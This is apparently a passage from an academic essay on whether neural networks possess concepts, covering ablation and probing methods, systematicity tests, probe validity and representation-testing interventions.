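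They compared five encoders, the networks that turn pictures into activations. One was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two came already trained from CLIP, a system trained on images with captions. They trained the other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, from scratch on the invented classes. The naming function and the detector were both linear classifiers trained on the encoder's output.

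For ablation they chose iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced mainly as a way to remove information about gender and other protected attributes. For a two-way distinction, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. The classifier has a list of weights w, and its verdict on an activation x depends on the weighted sum w·x.
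2. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along w, which gives x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w. Now w·x′ is zero for every input, so this classifier can no longer tell the inputs apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

The vectors for which w·x is zero form the classifier's nullspace, hence the name. The procedure must be repeated because several directions in activation space can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort perfectly into male-biased and female-biased words. After 35 rounds the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Lovering and Pavlick reported results after the first round only, reasoning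 that it removes the most salient direction.

### Three passes and a failure

In the grounding test, the researchers generated sets of pictures that differed only in one atomic concept and its direct consequences. The encoders led to the right name about 98% of the time. The researchers then made colour misleading by giving 99% of the training examples of a class the same colour and breaking that link in the test pictures. The pretrained models still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This drop does not count against Fodor's conditions because, as Lovering and Pavlick note, a system with explicit symbols could also learn the wrong lesson from such data.

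Lovering and Pavlick tested for types by training the detector on some classes and trying it on others. In the harder setting, all its examples of "horizontal" came from a single class, such as the daxes. It scored above 99% on classes it had seen and around 75% on new ones. Guessing would give 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke. More varied training examples improved the results. They counted this as a success, reasoning that Fodor's theory does not specify how much experience a learner needs.

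The modularity test also went mostly as they hoped. After they removed layout, the detector could no longer find layout but could usually still find shape and stroke. In the harder setting, the removal sometimes damaged the other concepts too. To decide how much damage was acceptable, they set a pass mark of 75% accuracy, which they call arbitrary. Fodor's theory doesn't support that figure, since he required concepts to be the same, not merely similar. The conclusion that the networks passed therefore depends partly on where they chose to set the pass mark.

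Human performance makes the 75% mark seem harder to justify. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to classify new pictures. Across 1,500 answers, the majority choice matched the correct class 63% of the time. People had far fewer examples than the networks, so the comparison is little evidence of who learns better. But if the researchers had applied the 75% mark to naming, people who undoubtedly have the concepts of an oval and a fuzzy edge would have failed. Lovering and Pavlick attribute many of the mistakes to perception, since fuzzy edges were hard to see, and this seems right. We must then allow that a network could miss the mark for the same reason.

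Every encoder failed the causality test. If the layout part of the activations helps to produce the name, the system should still be able to tell a "dax" from a "blick", which has a different shape, after that part is removed. It should only be able to guess between a "dax" and a "slup", which has a different layout. But its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. Further rounds of removal lowered it, but also harmed the concepts the researchers were trying to preserve. This failure also weakens the first result, because without evidence that the detected representations produce the names, 98% accuracy shows that the behaviour is grounded but not that the representations are grounded.

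### What the failed test tells us

Accuracy on layout should fall to chance if the network names pictures by way of a layout concept, the ablation removes that concept completely, and the test expresses Fodor's condition correctly. It did not fall to chance, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Because the result does not show which one, we cannot conclude from it that the networks lack concepts in Fodor's sense.

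Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it always requires other assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding theory. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. Lovering and Pavlick accept that their own test has this problem. They treat the ablation function as part of the system they are testing, and say they cannot tell whether the representation or the ablation was at fault.

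The cause may well lie in the network. It might represent "oval and horizontal" as a separate unit, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and use only that unit for naming. Whether this would violate Fodor's condition depends on whether the parts help to produce the unit. Lovering and Pavlick looked for signs that they do by training probes at successive layers. The atomic concepts did become detectable before the classes, and the overall error rates were roughly as expected if the classes were assembled from the atoms. But before the final layer, the two kinds of error mostly fell on different pictures, and a model that mistook ovals for rectangles in a given picture did not reliably choose the name for rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick considered this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they rely on the same representation.

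The removal tool is at least as suspect. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that one projection is usually not enough, and Lovering and Pavlick found that more projections did general damage. Later methods partly avoid this dilemma. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection based on the difference between class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and disturbed the remaining information less.

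Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, showed that the choice of tool can reverse a causal conclusion. They tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, uses information about the grammatical relations between words when it predicts a word. The intact model was right 94% of the time. An older method, iterative projection, removed 779 directions and reduced accuracy to 9%, but removing 779 random directions reduced it to 5%, so the drop could not be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. A newer method, LEACE, removed only 41 directions and reduced accuracy to 87%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%, which suggests that BERT does use the information.

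### The limits of linear removal

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better at detecting a concept than a constant guess, by any of a broad family of error measures, exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation, so if the average activations are equal, the average scores are too. The LEACE method makes the average activations equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

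A linear naming function like Lovering and Pavlick's could still identify layout after LEACE had removed all the linear information about it. Suppose a network records layout in two coordinates. In the first, horizontal pictures have low values and vertical ones high values, whatever the shape. In the second, this holds for ovals but is reversed for rectangles. A linear layout detector will rely on the first coordinate, because horizontal and vertical pictures have the same average in the second. LEACE would therefore leave the second coordinate unchanged. But the naming function scores each class separately, so it can use the second coordinate and a third one for shape to separate horizontal ovals, vertical ovals, horizontal rectangles and vertical rectangles. Its accuracy on layout would stay high even though the removal was perfect by the theorem's standard.

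Something like this happens in real models. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of face photographs. In every model, the erased attribute could still be detected among pictures that were alike in the other attribute. The effect might be weaker in Lovering and Pavlick's data, because they combined every layout with every shape, whereas many of the face attributes tended to occur together. A researcher could also use a non-linear tool, such as the one in *Shielded Representations* (2023), which finds what to remove with neural networks instead of linear classifiers, but would then have to show that this more powerful tool removed nothing else.

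Removal may be the wrong operation. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared ways of changing BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They used separate probes to score each method's completeness from 0 to 1. Iterative projection scored 0.33. A method that used the same classifiers, but pushed each activation across the boundary between singular and plural, scored 1.00. One explanation they offer is that every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so an activation with number deleted is unlike any the model or the probes have received. The low score may therefore partly reflect probe errors on unfamiliar activations.

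The same objection applies to the invented classes, because every picture has some layout. A better causality test might change the layout part of a dax's activations from horizontal to vertical and check whether the system then gives the name for vertical ovals with clean edges. Lovering and Pavlick expected that other tools would probably give different results, with the same representations doing better or worse. The later methods therefore make the failure weak evidence against the networks, though they don't show that the networks would pass.

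Fodor's theory, or the researchers' interpretation of it, could also be at fault. Fodor says that concepts are causes, but not that each constituent must act directly on the last step before speech, which is roughly what the test requires of the encoder's output. A network that assembled "dax" from its parts in early layers and then discarded the parts would satisfy a reasonable reading of his condition but fail the test. To give up the theory itself, we would need a system that failed every fair version of the test and yet did everything that concepts are supposed to explain.

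A single experiment can't narrow down the possible explanations for a negative result, but researchers can do so by testing their ablation tool on a network whose workings they know. They could build a network in which the only route from picture to name runs through separate units for layout, shape and stroke, then use the tool to ablate layout. If accuracy on layout stayed high, they would know the tool had failed. A tool that passed this check would deserve more trust when it gave a negative result elsewhere, although it might still fail on a network that stores concepts differently.

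### Systematicity as a test of behaviour

Lovering and Pavlick's conjunctions left out systematicity, which researchers have mostly tested through behaviour. In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) trained networks to recognise logical relations between sentences, such as the contradiction between "all pigs sleep" and "some pigs don't sleep", then substituted invented nouns and verbs. A reader who understands "all" and "some" can see that "all Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what a Jabberwock is. Some of the networks scored very highly on ordinary test sentences but did not treat words like "all" and "some" consistently when they appeared with unfamiliar words.

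Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own miniature language. Some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them. In one such language, "wif" means green, "dax" red and "lug" blue. "Blicket" puts the circle named before it on both sides of the one named after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. So "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. In each puzzle the network received worked examples and a new instruction to interpret. Practice on many languages was meant to teach it how to learn a new one, which is why the method is called meta-learning.

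Lake and Baroni then fixed the network's weights and tested it on a new language. In the same task, 25 people produced exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. The network scored 82.4% when the researchers sampled from its range of answers, and its most systematic training run reached 100% when they took its best answers. The two averages are close partly by design, because the training answers included typical human errors at about the human rate, so the perfect score is more impressive. On an existing benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", the method also cut the error rate for using a newly learned verb from 99.27% to 0.22%. But it failed completely on commands that required longer action sequences than those in training, and on three types of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that meta-learning does not prepare a standard network for tasks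 unlike those in its training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas replied in June 2026 with *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested the version of the network that generalised best, which was trained only on rule-governed answers. They kept Lake and Baroni's test language and worked examples but varied the final instruction. Of 100 randomly generated instructions, the network got 51 right however the researchers assigned words to colours, 24 right under only some assignments, and 25 wrong under every assignment.

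They examined one instruction closely because it differed very little from one that the network had mastered. Both had the form "x surround y after z thrice", but in the new one x was a different colour from y and z. The network gave the intended answer for 46% of the assignments of words to colours, or 64% when the worked examples were shuffled. If we also accept an answer based on another way of grouping the words, the figures rise to 70% and 86%. Performance also depended on which colour had appeared only on its own in the examples, though a systematic understanding of "surround" should not depend on colour. With the examples in fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

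Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule itself. The network had been trained on words that meant "repeat two times" up to "repeat eight times". It could not learn a word for nine repetitions, or even a word that left its input unchanged. When they trained a new network without any rules that gave four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training had included smaller and larger numbers.

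The failure at nine repetitions mostly confirms a limit that Lake and Baroni had already admitted. The failures with ordinary instructions are more serious, because those instructions were within the range the network had practised. It is less clear whether people would do better. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not make the same errors, but they did not test any people, and Lake and Baroni's participants were wrong about a fifth of the time on easier material. Another experiment provides positive evidence. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained by meta-learning handled combinations of colours and animals that its examples had not included.

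### Right answers and inner structure

Goodale and Mascarenhas have another objection, which would hold even if the network had made no mistakes. They imagine a group of minds whose language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list and use all four perfectly. But a list does not explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences rather than just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted that explanation, not just systematic behaviour.

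This is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, but it sets a higher standard for networks than for symbolic theories. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can write a symbolic grammar that allows a to stand before R but not after it. They reply that such a grammar needs an extra rule, whereas the simplest grammar is already systematic. But we can't infer from simplicity in the theorist's notation alone which minds evolution or training will produce. A defender of meta-learning could offer the rival explanation that minds are systematic because they have all had long practice at recombining words. Lake and Baroni suggest that practice may play such a role in childhood. This explanation requires practice to produce systematicity reliably, and the results with "surround" and with four repetitions indicate that in their network it did not.

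Whether a behavioural test is enough depends on the condition it is meant to test. Someone who identifies concepts with what a whole system can do may accept a sufficiently broad and varied test as direct proof. Evans requires a thinker to use the same ability in every thought that involves the concept, so correct answers support the attribution but do not guarantee it. Fodor requires constituents that cause the behaviour, so correct answers are even less direct evidence that his condition is met.

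## What a probe shows and what it assumes

A correct answer doesn't show which internal states produced it, so researchers who want evidence about those states examine activations directly, most often with a linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used such probes on image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate from one layer to the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues date the peak of this work to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information in activations.

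### Training a linear probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. If h is the network's activation for a word, the linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where A holds a row of weights for each label and b holds a constant for each label. Ah + b gives every label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two labels, such as "about coffee" and "not about coffee", the answer depends on whether a single weighted sum, w·h + b, is above zero.

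The training has five steps:

1. Take sentences whose words linguists have already labelled. Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection, with 45 labels.
2. Run the sentences through the network without changing its weights, and record the activations.
3. Adjust A and b in small steps so that the probe gives the correct labels a higher probability.
4. Halve the step size after each pass through the data that brings no improvement on a separate set of sentences, and stop after four such passes in a row.
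5. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences outside the training set.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the linear probe classified 97.2% of the words correctly. The network learned nothing from the labels, so the linguists alone determined what counted as a noun. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) makes this part of its definition of a probe, in which researchers define the features they are looking for independently of the system.

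### Concepts defined by examples

Network dissection looks for concepts in single units of an image network. Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017), using Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for the regions that show particular colours, textures, objects and so on. For each unit they chose a cut-off that only its strongest activations exceed. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) puts the cut-off at the top 0.5% of the unit's activations. If M is the area where the unit exceeds its cut-off and L is the area labelled with the concept, the overlap score is

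IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

which is the area they share divided by the area that either of them covers. A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept.

Suppose the labels mark 1,000 image patches as aeroplane, the unit is highly active in 500 patches, and 60 patches belong to both groups. The two groups together cover 1,440 patches, so the score is 60/1,440, or about 0.042. The unit counts as an aeroplane detector, although 88% of the patches where it is highly active are not labelled aeroplane.

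Freiesleben objects that nobody explained this low threshold, and that even the best published examples overlap with their concept by no more than 30%. Bau and colleagues say that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but not the claim that a particular unit detects aeroplanes. They also acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. Räz connects this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation in a limited set may be false because the true one is not in the set.

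With concept activation vectors, users can supply concepts of their own. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a user collects striped pictures and random pictures and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v has length one, stands at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. Let f(x) be the activation for a picture x, and let h be the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network computes from it. The network's sensitivity to stripes in that picture is

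S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves in the striped direction. The overall score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a value near 1 indicates that the concept mostly counts towards the class, a value near 0 indicates that the concept mostly counts against the class, and 0.5 indicates that the concept is neutral.

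The random pictures also affect the result. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the gradient ∇h is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so stripes count towards "zebra". Another set of random pictures might turn v by about 13 degrees, to (0.4, 0.92), which gives S = 0.8 − 0.92 = −0.12 and reverses the answer. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different random sets and averaging the scores. Averaging reduces chance variation, but not a bias in the way the vector is fitted. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes a test on artificial pictures of birds in which a widely used kind of vector wrongly gave one network a negative sensitivity to wings.

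In all these methods, the researcher defines the concept before she measures anything. She chooses the labels or examples and what to contrast them with, such as other parts of speech or random photographs. She decides what form a detector may take, for example a single unit or a weighted sum over a whole layer. She also sets the threshold for success, such as 4% overlap or a significant difference from randomly chosen vectors.

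Räz's doubt about the aeroplane detector extends to any concept defined by examples, because many concepts fit the same set of examples. For example, the pictures used to define "striped" may also all have high contrast. Users of concept activation vectors can add high-contrast pictures without stripes, which Räz counts as an advantage, but no set of pictures rules out every other concept.

As a partial remedy, Räz recommends looking for the same concept with methods that have different weaknesses. One could combine concept activation vectors with feature visualisation, in which researchers generate images that strongly activate a unit. Agreement between the two methods would be some evidence, but with either one a person still has to decide that "stripes" is the right word. Räz also suggests using artificial data with labels for the intermediate concepts, similar to the invented classes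 of Lovering and Pavlick.

Another difficulty is that concepts may not form one at a time. Räz uses colour words as an analogy. Languages with more colour words divide the same range of colours more finely, and the boundaries of all the words shift together. If a network's categories depend on each other in this way, a probe for a single concept may impose a boundary that the network does not have.

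### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A flexible enough probe can learn to assign labels that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of the word, so that "love" might always count as a preposition. Since no pattern connects words to random labels, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

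| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer was barely more accurate on the real labels than the linear probe, but far better at memorising random labels. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and it lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. The choice of measure also affects which of ELMo's first two layers appears to represent parts of speech better. Probes on the first layer are more accurate, but probes on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes on that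 layer use it as a shortcut. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

However, selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. To memorise random labels, a probe must first identify the word from its activation, which is easier when the layer encodes word identity clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it seem the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

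### A layer holds no more information than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a layer that encodes the labels and a probe that learns them. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

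H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For English parts of speech, they estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits and H(T | R) at 0.23 bits for BERT's activations. A probe that predicts better gives a closer estimate of the remaining uncertainty, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

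They then show that on this definition the experiment is pointless. Let S be the sentence.

1. The network computes its activations from S by a fixed rule.
2. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing something cannot add information about anything else. So I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).
3. Different sentences practically never produce exactly the same activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them.
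4. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).
5. The two quantities are therefore equal.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we know a priori what a perfect probe of BERT would tell us, which is how much a sentence reveals about its words' parts of speech. That is a fact about language, not about BERT. The argument does not depend on what the network has learned, so it also applies to an untrained network that represents different sentences differently. According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". It may be possible to decode which object a person is looking at from signals in the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects.

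A trained network may still make information easier to extract. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label indicates whether they match. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, its output is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so a linear probe can get all four right. The second layer has no more information about the label than the first, but a weighted sum can now use it. We can learn something about a layer from decodability only once we have decided what counts as easy extraction.

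Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But the probes' estimate of this information was higher for BERT in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the initial uncertainty, and in Turkish it was 4.2% lower. Probes with limited training data could not extract all the information, so even powerful probes partly measured how easy it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not attempt one.

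### On what grounds to choose a probe

Reflection on what concepts are gives little guidance on whether a probe should be linear. None of the conditions set by Evans, Peacocke or Fodor involves a boundary in activation space. Davies's requirement of a shared physical property comes closest, but a region with a curved boundary could meet it as well as a direction could, so his argument does not favour linear probes.

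For some purposes, researchers can agree by convention to use one kind of probe on every layer, provided they claim only that some layers do better with that probe. But the ELMo results show that two reasonable conventions can rank layers in opposite orders. Voita and Titov propose a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how long a message must be to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the description of the probe. The result is a length rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether the labels can be extracted, although that length still depends on the coding scheme.

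Researchers can also have an empirical reason for choosing linear probes. Many neuroscientists use only linear probes because they think these best imitate how one brain region extracts information from another. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that most steps between layers in language networks are non-linear. A researcher who wants to know what information the next layer can extract should therefore design her probe to resemble that layer. Her choice of probe would then be a hypothesis about the network, which could turn out to be false. Ivanova and colleagues also say that nobody had shown systematically that simpler probes find the features a network uses. The preference for linear probes has therefore mostly been a convention with a plausible empirical motive.

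### Equally accurate probes that track different things

Suppose researchers have settled on linear probes and found one that never makes a mistake. It may still not measure what they think it measures, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One score equals T. Another equals T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 the scores are:

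| Service | Food | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both are perfect by AUROC, the usual measure, which is the probability that a random positive case outranks a random negative one. But changing only the remarks about food from bad to good leaves the first score the same and raises the second by 0.6. If all four kinds of review are equally common, the second score averages 1.3 for good service and 0.3 for bad, so the change in food raises it by 60% of the difference between those averages.

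Klein measured this effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four settings. The first was service and food in restaurant reviews. In the second, he tried to separate surgeons from nurses regardless of gender. In the last two, he tried to separate negative from positive product reviews, first regardless of negation and then regardless of whether the writers mention themselves. For each setting he built 70 ordinary linear probes, using seven layers and several fitting methods. He varied how often the target attribute and the unwanted one, which he calls a nuisance, occurred together in the training data. Then he compared the probes' scores before and after edits meant to change only the nuisance. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Klein used only the edits that two language models both judged successful.

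When the target and the nuisance matched in 90% of the training examples, probes with equivalent accuracy differed widely in their sensitivity to the nuisance. On Qwen, changing the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between classes. Changing the gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42%, and adding or removing a mention of the writer moved the sentiment score by 11% to 22%. Negation had little effect, between 3% and 12%. Accuracy and sensitivity were positively correlated in some settings and negatively in others, so more accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive.

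Mentions of the writer have almost no connection with sentiment in ordinary product reviews, yet the probes picked them up at least as strongly as negation, which is common in negative reviews. The effect therefore came from the correlation in the probe's training data. When Klein removed that correlation, most of the systematic effect disappeared. Choosing probes for their accuracy on cases where target and nuisance disagree also reduced it. When he included probes from which he had first removed the nuisance directions, the effect of food on the service score in Qwen fell from 69% to 34%, while AUROC fell by less than one point.

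Klein does not conclude that probes are invalid. He tested only one or two nuisances per data set, two fairly small models, and linear probes. The two judges often disagreed, and he could check them against human labels only for the restaurant reviews. Other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as faulty, mostly where the editing model had added a negation. His measures also concern what a score tracks in a text and do not show what the model computes with it.

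### A direction that changes with the prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar problem in the choice of which prompts to contrast. Some researchers try to tell from a model's activations whether it registers that it is being tested. They average the activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average over prompts that suggest ordinary use, and check how well the resulting direction separates new cases. Two published studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this separation improves or worsens with model size.

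Noël wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and score was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary-use phrasing moved the correlation from 0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score.

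A correlation over four models is weak evidence about size, but chance does not explain the reversals, since each pair gave similar trends on separate halves of the test items. More test items would not help much. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable comparisons between models, Noël estimates that unlimited items would bring the current design to 0.021 and unlimited prompts would bring it to 0.541. Directions from different pairs were somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. Directions from the same pair on different items reached 0.9995. Noël limits his conclusion to the measuring procedure and does not deny that models represent being evaluated.

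### Construct validity

One could object, given these results, that probing is stipulation, because "the concept of coffee" might just mean whatever a given probe responds to. The best reply comes from psychology, where researchers measure anxiety and intelligence even though they can neither observe them directly nor define them to everyone's satisfaction. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a test's place in a wider theory justifies calling it a test of such an attribute, or construct. The theory predicts how scores should relate to other tests and to behaviour, and if the predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that different measures of one construct should agree (convergent evidence), and that a measure should not merely reflect some other construct (discriminant evidence).

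For the coffee probe, convergent evidence would be that probes trained on different sentences agree, and that the score is high for a sentence about espresso that never uses the word "coffee". Discriminant evidence would be that the score stays low when a sentence mentions tea, mugs or breakfast instead. These tests can show that a probe's name is wrong. A direction that is supposed to track evaluation has weak convergent evidence if it changes with the wording of the contrast. A score that is supposed to track service fails the discriminant test if it follows the food instead.

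Validation still requires researchers to know where the target concept ends, because otherwise they can't say that an edit changes only the nuisance. This can be hard, as in Klein's experiments with negation. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation, but it may also make the opinion stronger, and people could reasonably disagree about whether strength is part of sentiment or a separate attribute. Researchers also have to think of the rival explanations, and Klein accepts that passing his tests for one nuisance shows nothing about the others.

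The theory must also be about the right construct. A probe might pass every test as a measure of whether a text is about coffee, but so might a search program that reads only the text, and nobody would infer that the search program has the concept of coffee. To validate a measure of concept possession, researchers need a theory of what else a system with the concept should be able to do. The obvious candidates are the conditions philosophers have proposed, such as recombination and characteristic inferences. An empiricist can treat these conditions as predictions and drop one if it keeps failing in systems that satisfy the rest, but she needs some conditions of this kind before any measurement can count as evidence about concepts.

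## Interventions: whether the network uses the information, and whether it can be wrong

A probe can pass every test of validity and still extract information that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether and how the output changes. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out what such an experiment must show to support the claim that a network represents something. It takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an operation on activations.

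One of its examples is a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this suggestion, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and what would make one of its internal states mistaken.

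### Information, use and error

Harding divides a network at a chosen layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the later layers turn that activation into an output. The candidate for representing a property, such as part of speech, is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. The criteria are:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
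- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation for a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A representation can be wrong, which distinguishes it from a correlation. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. Harding makes the possibility of error a condition because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, they would fail to represent the part of speech of "waltzes" rather than misrepresent it.

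Philosophers disagree about how to state these conditions precisely, so Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a definition. The conditions also apply to parts of a network and to single properties. For example, a layer of BERT might meet all three for the property of being a noun, although BERT could not combine that property with others in the way Evans's constraint requires for a concept.

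Information is the easiest criterion to test, because it requires only a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs. This test alone excludes hardly anything because, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, a layer normally contains as much information as the sentence it came from.

Use is harder to test. Researchers know every weight in the later layers, but a list of weights doesn't reveal how those layers tell nouns from verbs. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the later layers. The stand-ins are all the successful probes that could plausibly resemble the way those layers extract the property. For the time being, this means probes that are linear and no larger than their accuracy requires. An edit a, which turns an activation h into a(h), ablates the property only if every such probe g becomes less certain:

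H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the entropy of the probe's prediction, which is highest when the probe gives every label the same probability. The edit must also leave other information alone. For any other property Y, the predictions of its probes should hardly change:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without this control, researchers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", one activation may carry both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. An edit aimed at number might scramble the structure, and researchers would then blame the wrong verb form on the loss of number.

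The network uses the information if ablating it makes the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the subject's number, ablating that information should move both figures towards 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses number. If the output gets worse on inputs where the property is irrelevant, that suggests the ablation affected something else.

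To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the activation towards a particular answer. If q is the distribution they want, every plausible probe should move closer to it:

D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

and probes for other properties should again stay the same. When q is the truth about the input, the edit is a correction. Harding then says that an activation misrepresents the property exactly when correcting it improves the output in the expected way. What counts as an improvement depends on the task, which the researcher stipulates, so the test leaves open whether a network has standards of its own by which it could be wrong.

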